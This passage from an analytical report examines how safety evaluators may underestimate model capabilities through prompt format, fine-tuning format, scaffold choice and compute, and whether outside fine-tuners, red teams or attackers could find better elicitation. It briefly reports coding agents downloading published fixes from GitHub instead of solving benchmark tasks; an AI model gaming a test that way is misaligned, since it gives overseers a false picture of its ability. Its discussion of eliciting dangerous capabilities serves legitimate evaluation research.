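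Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on RL for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found the same problem in most of them. The starting scores these papers reported were much lower than those in the official Qwen releases or standardized evaluations. In several cases, the model's score after RL was below the better estimate of its score before RL. They suggest mundane causes, such as the wrong prompt format, a poor choice of sampling temperature, a limit on answer length or a script that failed to find the answer in the text.

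They compared published scores and didn't rerun the trained models under the better settings. Some comparisons were also between a model tested without examples and one that had seen a few. The critique therefore shows that the papers hadn't established how much RL helped, not that it didn't help. This work was in mathematics, where the models are public and thousands of people can check the baseline, but fewer people can check the baseline of a bioweapons evaluation.

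### Recall of the test questions

A better prompt or a few steps of RL might also help a model retrieve answers that it saw in pre-training. That gain would be a poor guide to what the model could do for a malicious user with a new problem.

Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model did this for any problem in LiveMathBench, a newer set. The team then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Training on these with correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, which eventually did better than the best of its 16 attempts before training. Random rewards gave no reliable gain.

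This suggests that some of the apparent lack of ability on MATH-500 was a failure to recall answers, and that RL with correct rewards can add something that prompting doesn't. Shao and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the AIME. Random rewards raised the model's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 contest, but the gains from all the weak and spurious rewards largely vanished on the 2025 contest, which took place after the model's release. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that these rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

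Others doubt that recall explains everything. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports experiments on training data that, as far as its authors can tell, do not overlap with Qwen's. The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) treats the dispute as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the format explanation. It trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint with coin-flip rewards on prompts in which random tokens replaced the question. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, the model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different when the instruction was removed. Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. Since the training contained neither maths questions nor information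 about correct answers, it is hard to see how it could have taught the models mathematics. The original 20.5% evidently greatly underestimated what the OLMo-2 checkpoint could do.

### Ten examples are sometimes enough

Supervised fine-tuning can have the same effect with very little data. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 10 step-by-step solutions for each benchmark. Its average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 64.0%. Solutions with wrong answers worked nearly as well, at 62.6%, much as they did in the larger experiments on reasoning traces. Training on 10 answers without the steps lowered the average to 8.3%.

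The gain varied little with the choice of examples. Over five runs with different random sets of 10, the score on MATH-500 averaged 81.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Training on more data, up to 2,500 examples from each source, never beat the average the model reached with 10. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learned to imitate the form of a worked solution.

But their starting score may also have been too low. They measured 54.2% on MATH-500 and 16.1% on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, close to what Liu and colleagues got with Qwen's template. Without a template, the same model scored 69.0% and 34.7%. After training on 10 examples, it scored 81.2% and 38.8%. If the test settings were comparable, deleting the template would have recovered a bit more than half of the gain on MATH-500 and about four-fifths of the gain on OlympiadBench.

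An evaluator could easily have missed this. When Yang and colleagues put two solved examples in the prompt, which is the obvious thing to try, the untuned model's score fell from 51.8% to 48.0% on MATH-500 and from 57.7% to 28.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Its score rose on OlympiadBench. Someone who looked only at the first two results might have decided that prompting could not improve the score further, and credited fine-tuning with the whole gain.

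The 10 examples helped some other models much less. DeepSeek-Math-7B went from 9.9% to 10.2% on a slightly larger set of benchmarks, while DeepSeek's own instruction-trained version scored 37.8%. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 3.6% to 11.2%, compared with 38.9% for its instruction-trained version. The official versions had far more training, so format can't explain the whole difference. But an evaluator who ran the 10-example test on DeepSeek-Math-7B and saw almost no gain would have been wrong to conclude that fine-tuning couldn't improve it.

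### Training every model on the test task

The strongest case that enough fine-tuning removes the effects of format comes from a comparison of 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) asked why newer models did better than older ones pre-trained with the same amount of compute. They suspected that developers had started adding test-like material, such as instructions and multiple-choice questions, to the pre-training data. The newer models would then have had more practice with that kind of question, which isn't cheating in the usual sense because they needn't have seen the actual test questions.

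To measure the advantage, the researchers fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is a model's accuracy, C is its pre-training computation, c is the point at which models begin to do better than chance, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the average lead of the newer models after accounting for computation. α determines how quickly accuracy rises with computation.

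They then fine-tuned every model on the same data and fitted the equation again. The data were about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for the multiple-choice tests and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K.

| Test | Newer models' lead before fine-tuning | Lead after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
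| ARC (school science), rewritten as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag (common sense), rewritten as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

None of the remaining differences was statistically significant. The older models had gained much more from the fine-tuning, and some that started at random guessing had improved by double digits.

The ARC and HellaSwag results show most directly that format was involved. Evaluators usually score these tests by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the full text of each answer. Scored this way, newer and older models trained with the same amount of computation did about equally well. The newer models pulled ahead only when the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter. Conversely, their lead on MMLU almost disappeared when the models no longer had to choose a letter. So the newer models' lead came mostly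 from being better at multiple choice, not from knowing more.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also checked that their method could remove an advantage whose cause they knew. Using only older models, they fine-tuned copies on the task data, which put the copies ahead of the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When they then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, each lead fell to 0.6 points.

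An evaluator who skipped this step could mistake an unfamiliar format for a lack of ability. Before fine-tuning, every model in the Pythia family did no better than chance on the two main tests, so making them larger appeared to bring no benefit. After fine-tuning, they followed the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. With fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, the older models' MMLU scores rose above chance at less than one-twentieth of the pre-training computation previously required. Fine-tuning also changed the rankings, moving models by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K.

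Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format*, used the same remedy to test models partway through pre-training. Many could pick out the text of the right answer but failed to give its letter. Fine-tuning on separate multiple-choice questions improved their ability to answer in that format on all but one test dataset. Because the practice questions can come from another dataset, an evaluator might be able to teach the format with harmless material before testing for dangerous knowledge.

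These experiments support, with some limits, the argument that competent fine-tuning runs converge. They compare different models after training on one format per task, whereas step 4 is about one model after training on different formats. The leads in the table are also averages, so they could hide large errors for individual models. Training on 600,000 maths problems may also have taught the older models some mathematics as well as the test format.

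The amount of data matters most for practical evaluations. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that comparing models fairly generally takes a lot of fine-tuning, and that suitable data may be expensive or unavailable. The evaluator with 2,000 faulty protocols has a fiftieth as many examples as they used for multiple choice. If her model is unfamiliar with her chosen format, her data might correct the problem, as 10 examples did for Qwen, or do almost nothing, as with DeepSeek-Math.

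## Why many independent parties find formats that evaluators miss

An evaluator who suspects that she chose a poor format can fine-tune the model again with another one, but she will run out of time or money after a few tries. If the developer releases the weights, hundreds of other people may try their own formats. Chapman's warning is about these people. Even if none of them is better at fine-tuning than the evaluator, one of them may happen to choose a format that reveals a capability she missed.

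### The odds of a better draw

Suppose that evaluators try k formats and outsiders try N, and that all of these are independent draws from the same pool. Each of the N + k formats is then equally likely to be the best, so the best one belongs to an outsider with probability

N / (N + k).

If evaluators try 3 formats and outsiders try 300, and each format is equally likely to be the best, there is a 99% chance that an outsider finds the best one. This probability doesn't measure how much capability the evaluators missed, because it would be the same even if the best format beat theirs by only a hundredth of a point.

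The size of the gap depends on how scores are distributed across formats. If the distribution is normal, the best of 3 randomly chosen formats scores on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 300 scores about 2.9 above it. If the standard deviation is 2 or 3 points, that difference of about two standard deviations comes to 4 to 6 points, which a modest safety margin would cover. Going from 300 formats to 3,000 would add only 0.7 standard deviations more.

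The gap is much larger if a few formats form a separate cluster with higher scores. Suppose that 98% of formats lead to a score of about 40% in the protocol example and the other 2% lead to 65%. The probability that three tries all miss the higher cluster is 0.98³, or 94%. The probability that at least one of 300 tries finds it is 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or 99.8%. The evaluators would report 40%, and somebody else would almost certainly get 65%.

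| Share of formats in the higher cluster | 3 tries miss it | 300 tries find it | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 100.0% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 100.0% | 72.9% |
| 2% | 94.1% | 99.8% | 93.9% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| 0.01% | 100.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

With these numbers of tries, the risk peaks when about 1.5% of formats are in the higher cluster. If good formats are common, the evaluators will probably find one too, and if they are extremely rare, probably nobody will. Chapman's fine-tuned chess models fell into two clusters, but the better format was an obvious one to try, so chess belongs near the top of the table.

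Ordinary variation between formats therefore poses little threat, but rare formats that work far better would pose a significant one. Whether such formats exist is an empirical question.

### How much prompt formats differ

Most of the measurements come from prompting, because testing a prompt takes much less compute than a training run. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a grammar that generates equivalent prompt formats by changing the separators, spacing, capitalization and list numbering but not the words. They tested Llama 2 and Falcon models on 53 classification tasks, with 10 random formats per task. The median gap between the best and worst formats' scores was 7.5 points.

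The expected spread of 10 draws from a normal distribution is about 3.1 standard deviations, so a spread of 7.5 points suggests a standard deviation of roughly 2.4. With that standard deviation, going from 3 tries to 300 would raise the expected best score by about 5 points.

Some tasks had much larger spreads than this, above 70 points. In one of them, a model had to sort passages into four types of stereotype. It scored 4.3% when the prompt labelled the fields "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% without the colons. Guessing would get about 25%, so the first format was evidently broken, and an evaluator would probably notice.

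Sclar and colleagues also searched 320 formats per task on two larger models. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points, and its spread was at least 14.8 points on a quarter of the tasks. That search cost less than $10 per task on average. Llama 2 70B had a median spread of 17.1 points.

Two of their findings suggest that evaluators can't easily search more cleverly than everyone else. When they changed one small feature of a format and then another, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as expected by chance. An evaluator therefore can't find the best format through a series of small improvements, and may do little better than someone who picks formats at random. Formats that worked well for one model often worked badly for another, so the best format for an earlier model may not help with a new one.

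The spread in scores across formats includes both gains above the average and losses below it, and only the gains matter here. Results from Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, let us separate the two. They tested 30 different characters as the separator between solved examples in a prompt and changed nothing else. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% on MMLU, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. It scored highest with "@", at 78.6%, and lowest with "?", at 33.0%.

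If these scores were normally distributed, the best and worst of 30 would each be about 2 standard deviations from the mean. The best was only 1.1 above it, while the worst was 4.1 below. Someone who happened to pick "?" would have badly underestimated GPT-4o, but someone who started with an ordinary separator could have gained little by trying the others.

It is hard to say whether newer models are less sensitive to prompt format. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML prompts in which sensitivity fell with greater capability but didn't disappear.

 

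Su and colleagues found no such improvement with size. Llama 3.1 70B varied by 40 points on a common-sense test, while the 8B version varied by 29. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a review of this literature, still treats the problem as unsolved and notes that instruction-tuned models do worse with valid phrasings they didn't see in training.

Some of this sensitivity should be easy to remove. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analyses 140,000 answers from four models and finds that much of the difference in accuracy came from whether a script could read the answer. This is the same problem as the badly formatted baseline, and fine-tuning usually corrects it. Fine-tuning also removed most of the differences between Chapman's wordings, so the differences found in prompting studies are probably larger than those that would remain after training.

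### A thousand training recipes

Large searches over fine-tuning data are rare because every attempt needs a training run. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find the best dataset for teaching a small model to reason. They typically trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples, changed one step of the data recipe at a time, and compared average scores over eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. They mostly varied the content of the examples, so the experiments don't test format, but they show how fine-tuning results vary across many reasonable options.

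Across 27 sources of programming questions, average scores ranged from 21.6% to 38.8%, but the second and third best sources were close to the top, at 38.4% and 37.7%. Mathematics questions produced a similar pattern, with the top three sources at 38.1%, 37.4% and 36.2% and the worst at 24.4%. Other choices hardly mattered. Nine ways of removing duplicates and sampling answers for the science data all scored within 2 points of one another, and no method of filtering out bad answers clearly beat keeping every answer.

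As with GPT-4o's separators, it was easier to do much worse than the typical good choice than to do much better. But a search this small could easily miss a rare cluster of much better options. If 2% of options were far better than the rest, the chance of missing all of them would be 58% with 27 tries and 55% with 30 separators.

The best teacher was harder to guess. DeepSeek-R1 beats QwQ-32B by 8 to 23 points on three of the benchmarks, yet students trained on QwQ's traces scored higher, by 1.9 points with code data and 2.6 with mathematics data. Students trained on traces from a third reasoning model, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, scored about 14 or 15 points lower than those trained on QwQ's. An evaluator who chose Phi-4-reasoning-plus as the teacher would have seriously underestimated the student.

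Guha and colleagues kept the winner of each step and built the next step on it. The search model leaves this out because each outsider draws only once. Researchers who start from the best published recipe can get better results than the same number of people working separately. The first model in this line of work scored 14.3% on the 2024 AIME and the fourth scored 69.0%, although much of that gain probably came from increasing the dataset from 17,000 examples to 1.2 million.

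Guha and colleagues describe exploring so many options as prohibitively expensive for many researchers. But they published the datasets and models, so anyone who copies the result pays almost nothing for the search, as with the start-up in METR's objection.

The long reasoning trace is probably the best example so far of an unusual format that worked much better, but outsiders found it by following OpenAI's lead, not by trying formats at random.

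### How many outsiders there are

Three hundred tries is realistic for a popular open-weight model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and counts 146 derivatives of a single IBM model, Granite 3.1. With N = 146 and k = 3, an outsider would still have the best format 98% of the time. Derivative counts are very uneven across models, though. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 69% of new derivatives by February 2026 and Meta's Llama models for 11%.

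These counts are only a rough guide to N. They include compressed copies and merges of existing models, which aren't new attempts at fine-tuning, and they leave out models that people train privately. Very few of the attempts relate to dangerous tasks.

Outsiders also copy one another. If 300 people all follow one of 10 tutorials, they make only about 10 distinct draws, and their chance of finding a 2% cluster falls from 99.8% to 18%. But copying also spreads a good format once somebody has found it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of model downloads go to models that have been modified at least twice, so some people are building on other people's derivatives.

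*Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) tested what independent parties produce by running about 2,000 public derivatives of four models on questions about mathematics, code, science, common sense and general knowledge. Most were poor, and some were broken. A derivative picked at random scored 11 to 18 points below the best official release in its family.

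The search model assumes that everyone's draws are equally good, so its results change a lot if outsiders are less skilled than evaluators. If outsiders' scores are normally distributed but average two standard deviations below the evaluators', the best of 300 outsiders will only about match the best of 3 evaluators. Lack of skill also weakens the argument from rare clusters. Suppose each person has a 2% chance of trying a format in the right cluster, but only one in ten of those who do can train the model competently. Then 300 people have about a 45% chance of finding the cluster.

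Some derivatives were nevertheless better than the official releases:

| Family | Official release, all tasks | Best derivative, all tasks | Official release, mathematics | Best derivative, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.6% | 73.2% | 83.5% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.3% | 79.1% | 89.7% | 92.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.6% | 69.6% | 40.6% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.3% | 74.7% | 83.2% | 96.0% |

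The gains over all tasks were small except for Mistral 7B, the oldest of the four. The larger gains in mathematics can't be attributed to format alone, because many of these derivatives were trained on new data. The Llama derivative that scored 96.0% came from Nvidia, so the gains weren't all lucky finds by small actors.

Good derivatives can also go unnoticed. Of the 24 winners that Kahana and colleagues identified, 19 had no published performance figures. Their search method typically found one of the best few models in each family with an average of only 50 questions per model. It asks every model a few questions, drops all but 100, and uses the remaining questions on those. A malicious user with a good test could search other people's fine-tunes this way without training anything.

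### The best of many noisy scores

Testing many formats also inflates the best score found. Suppose that 300 formats all have a true score of 50%, and each outsider tests one of them on 200 questions. The standard error of each score is about 3.5 points, so the best of the 300 scores will be about 60% on average, while the best of three evaluators' scores will be about 53%. The best outsider's format will appear to be 7 points better than the evaluators' best, even though all the formats have the same true score.

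Real differences between formats make this less extreme. If true scores have a standard deviation of τ and the test adds noise with a standard deviation of σ, then with normal distributions the expected true advantage of the winner is

observed advantage × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

With τ = 2.4 points, as estimated from Sclar and colleagues' data, and σ = 3.5, the best-scoring of 300 tries will score about 12 points above average but really be only about 4 points better. Testing it on new questions would reveal most of the exaggeration. Guha and colleagues took a similar precaution by keeping four benchmarks out of their search until the end. Their final model beat the other models in their comparison on three of the four.

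Kahana and colleagues' smallest overall gain, 0.8 points for Qwen2.5 7B, is about equal to the standard error of one score on their 2,500 questions. Because they chose the best of several hundred models, a gain this small is weak evidence of any improvement. Llama's 12.8-point gain on mathematics is much too large to be explained by sampling error and selection.

Adding more questions to a test doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) examined a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that had gained 20 Elo points on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Correcting for style reduced the gain to 15 points overall, and in mathematics it turned a gain of 10 points into a loss of 12. An outsider's higher score may therefore come partly from answers that look better.

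### An open contest for hacking agents

Palisade Research, which studies the offensive abilities of AI systems, deliberately tried outside search. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking contests from March 2025 in which AI agents competed alongside human teams. Each challenge hid a string of text that teams could find only by breaking a code or exploiting a weakness. The first contest had 20 challenges, a 48-hour limit and $7,500 in prizes. The second was an existing annual competition with 62 challenges.

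| Agent | Built or run by | First contest (of 20) | Second contest (of 62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Outside team | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Code | Palisade | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | Outside team | 19 | Did not enter |
| Imperturbable | Outside team | 19 | Did not enter |
| Cyagent | Outside team | 18 | Did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | Outside team | 14 | Did not enter |
| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 | 2 |
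| Aider | Palisade | Did not enter | 3 |

Palisade set the first contest's difficulty so that React&Plan, its own earlier agent, would solve about half the challenges. If Palisade had tested only that agent, it would have missed five challenges that others could solve. But its second attempt, an off-the-shelf coding agent with a prompt for hacking contests, tied with the best outsiders, although CAI finished one place ahead because it was faster.

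In the second contest, CAI solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's best agent, which looks like a clearer win for outside search. But the gap arose because about two-thirds of the challenges required an agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade hadn't designed its software to do that.

More effort didn't visibly help in the first contest. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their agent and Imperturbable's developer had spent 17, yet both solved 19 challenges. But the maximum score was 20, which left little room to measure a difference between them.

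Palisade also had trouble recruiting teams. It invited 14 to the first contest, and two accepted. Volunteers brought the number of outside teams to five, and only one of those entered the second contest. The designs that participants described differed in their scaffolds and prompts, not in how they formatted fine-tuning data. The contests support asking outsiders for help, but they are a very small test of what hundreds of independent parties would find.

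The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that, outside contests, third parties have also reportedly used scaffolding to reveal greater cyber capabilities in some models than pre-release tests had measured.

### Whether a red team can keep up

Clymer, writing for Redwood Research, argues that a well-staffed red team can match the people who are actually dangerous. A team of 100 full-time contractors, he says, would probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse the model, and each contractor would probably be more skilled. If the red team tries 300 formats and lone attackers try 10 between them, an attacker finds the best format only 3% of the time.

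This is a strong reply to the simplest version of Chapman's worry, because most of the 300 outsiders aren't trying to hurt anyone. If only 3 of them are malicious, those 3 have a 6% chance of finding a 2% cluster by themselves. They also need to recognize the better format, which is hard if they can't easily check the answers, as with laboratory protocols.

The red team has to spread its members across different formats, because a hundred people refining the same format still test only one, however skilled they are.

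Clymer accepts that the red team won't be more capable than the whole open-source community, but argues that lone attackers depend on the methods this community publishes, and the red team can read the same papers. In the example above, if one of the 297 harmless outsiders finds the better format and publishes it, both the attackers and the red team can use it.

A red team that finishes before release can use only the methods published by then, while an attacker can wait for better ones. Clymer's comparison applies to a deployment in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. He concedes that over a longer period, fine-tuning and scaffolding methods might improve radically, and that a developer probably can't find a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community.

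He suggests forecasting these improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance. This can work while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can restrict access if a new test goes badly. Once the weights are public, the same test might reveal the problem, but the developer could no longer withdraw the model.

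## How large measured elicitation gaps are

A developer forecasting how much outsiders might improve a released model needs to know how much they have improved earlier ones. Few researchers have measured the effect of fine-tuning format by itself, but many more have measured the gains from better tools, a different scaffold, more computation or further training. Those results help show how large the format effects are by comparison.

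### Gains in units of training compute

Ten points on a maths test and ten points on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C, and some technique then raises its score to p\*. If a model without the technique would need training compute C′ to reach p\*, then

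CEG = C′ / C.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters whose developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. On tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates, it beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Toolformer's CEG on those tests is therefore more than 20, and the fine-tuning used only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

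Most of the techniques in the survey had a CEG above 5, and many were above 20. Some changed only the prompt. Adding a few solved examples had a CEG of more than 26 on one language benchmark, and asking for step-by-step reasoning had a CEG of more than 9 on many benchmarks.

These figures probably overstate what a typical attempt would achieve. Davidson and colleagues took them from the papers that introduced each technique, and researchers rarely write papers about techniques that failed. The gains are also narrow, since a calculator helps with arithmetic while 20 times as much training helps with almost everything. OpenAI's instruction training had a CEG above 3,900 for following instructions but produced no gain on many other language benchmarks.

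### METR's comparison with a new model generation

METR (2024) tested models on 195 tasks, ranging from building a web server to answering hard science questions. With the same simple scaffold, the base version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time. This gain from OpenAI's post-training was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

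METR then tried to improve on the June version by switching from plain-text commands to OpenAI's chat messages and function-calling syntax, adding tools, and training a reward model to choose among eight possible actions at every step. These changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant gain. The switch to chat messages was almost purely a change of format, and it can't have raised the score much unless one of the later changes lowered it.

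METR may have overestimated the first gap, because it spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. It may have underestimated the second, because it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service and did not try obvious techniques such as training on human demonstrations.

Gringras and Salahshoor cite this work as showing that elicitation makes much more difference than model version. METR's figures don't support that. OpenAI's post-training mattered about as much as a new model generation, and METR's own additions mattered much less. An evaluator who tests a raw base model could greatly underestimate its capabilities, but large gains are harder to find once someone has competently trained the model to act as an agent.

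### Swapping the scaffold

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a larger effect when it compared a minimal scaffold with the best scaffolds from outside developers on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the gap peaked in late 2024, when the better scaffolds increased the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, even the newest model in a minimal scaffold had not matched the previous generation's best agent. AISI's latest tests show signs that the gap is narrowing, but it can't say whether scaffolds now matter less, the benchmark has become too easy, or scaffold developers haven't yet caught up with the newest models.

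METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also tested whether the choice of scaffold affects a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Critics had suspected that METR's general-purpose scaffolds underestimated time horizons, given how much work Anthropic and OpenAI had put into their commercial coding agents. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and compared them with its own scaffolds by resampling the results many times. Claude Code outperformed METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex did so in 14.5%. Neither difference was significant.

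METR's connection to the commercial agents was still rough. Its scoring code initially rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR had to rescore them. GPT-5 in Codex also offered further help even though no user was present, since people mostly use these products interactively.

GPT-5 looks more sensitive to the choice of scaffold in the public results for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports scores from 33.9% with the Mini-SWE-Agent scaffold to 49.6% with Codex. But these are leaderboard entries from different teams, not a controlled experiment.

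The best control is to run the same scaffold twice. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds (which they call harnesses) and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard software tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model altered 26%.

A larger set of 445 tasks allowed more precise comparisons. Averaged over four models, scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons on individual models.

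There were exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in the third scaffold, OpenCode, than in the other two, apparently because OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. Yet OpenCode was the best scaffold for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, where it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. An evaluator couldn't have used one model's results to choose the best scaffold for the other.

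Other studies also found small or inconsistent effects. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), three scaffolds differed by at most 8 points on the same model, and only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero. However, one scaffold could use 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. *SciWorkBench* (2026) compared Claude Code with Codex on scientific work and found that neither was consistently better across four models.

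*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports substantial variation between scaffolds. Some of this variation may come from how well each scaffold connects to the benchmark. Liu and Han point out that one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. An evaluator who used only the minimal connection would have underestimated the agent by 54 percentage points.

### Changing only how an agent writes its edits

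Suppose a line in a program reads "count > 10" and should read "count >= 10". With string replacement, a coding agent quotes the old line exactly, including its indentation, and then gives the new one. With a patch, it copies some unchanged lines around the mistake and marks the old line with a minus sign and the new one with a plus sign. Either way, it has to find the same mistake and make the same correction.

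In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, the security researcher Can Bölük (2026) added a third format. His scaffold puts a short tag on every line the model reads, so the model can replace a line by naming its tag instead of reproducing the old text. He tested 16 models on 180 small bugs he had inserted into files from React, a web programming library.

In Bölük's benchmark, Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model from xAI, scored 6.7% with patches and 68.3% with another format. Most of its patches had failed for mechanical reasons, which hid its ability to fix the bugs. Patches were the worst format for nearly every model, while the tags matched or beat string replacement for most. Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3% with the tags, 5 points above its best result with the other formats.

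The bugs were simple, and the instructions often named the function containing the mistake, so editing was an unusually large part of each task. An evaluator could also have noticed that half of a model's edits were failing and switched to another format. The extreme result for Grok therefore comes from another badly formatted baseline. The smaller gains over string replacement better indicate how much a competent evaluator might miss.

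Several other comparisons found modest effects. In one setting in *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026), rewriting the whole file scored 67.6, string replacement 65.8 and patches 64.0. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) also found significantly lower accuracy with a patch-like format, but similar results for string replacement and rewriting a block. In *CODESTRUCT* (2026), removing GPT-5-mini's structured editing tool and leaving it with string replacement lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points but raised costs by 38.7%, because the model needed more attempts.

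Even a change of symbols can affect performance. *Diff-XYZ* (2025) replaced the plus and minus signs in patches with the words ADD and DEL, and marked unchanged lines CON. Models did poorly with this version in most settings.

None of these experiments fine-tuned a model on each format, though doing so might have removed the differences. Fine-tuning can also make a model more dependent on one format. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on transcripts from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while base models varied far less. An evaluator who trains a model in one scaffold and tests it in another could badly underestimate its capability.

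### More computation and more knowledge

Some gains come from letting the model work longer. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks only when allowed at least 10 million tokens per attempt. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. The Decoder's report on the same research gives a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. But when METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, the model's preliminary time horizon barely changed.

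Run-time computation can partly replace training. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, making up for a 10-fold cut in training compute takes about 10^1.4, or 25, times as much compute at run time. Making up for a g-fold cut would then take about g^1.4 times as much.

This gives a rough way to check whether extra computation alone could explain a large CEG. In one technique that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, the model writes 100 solutions and a verifier picks the best. It had a CEG above 26 on a maths benchmark and used about 200 times as much computation per answer. A CEG of 26 corresponds to about 96 times as much computation per answer (26^1.4), so the extra computation could account for a gain of that size. Toolformer needed no more computation per answer, so extra computation can't explain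 its gain.

It isn't clear how much of Toolformer's gain came from skill and how much from knowledge, because a search engine supplies facts that the model may lack. The same problem arises with coding agents. When Liu and Han allowed web access in early runs, agents downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the internet.

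Fine-tuning can also add knowledge. One project in Davidson and colleagues' survey achieved a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 67 on maths benchmarks by training on cleaned scientific text. This training used about 10% as much compute as the original training run and probably taught the model some mathematics, so not all of the gain can be counted as elicitation.

### The measurements side by side

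| Study | Model | What changed | Before and after | Who found it | Time after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2024 | GPT-4 | The developer's post-training | 5% to 30% | OpenAI | 3 months |
| METR, 2024 | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Prompts, tools and a reward model | 30% to 38%, not significant | METR | 9 months |
| AISI | Best models of late 2024 | Outside scaffold instead of a minimal one | Almost 40% higher | Outside developers | Not given |
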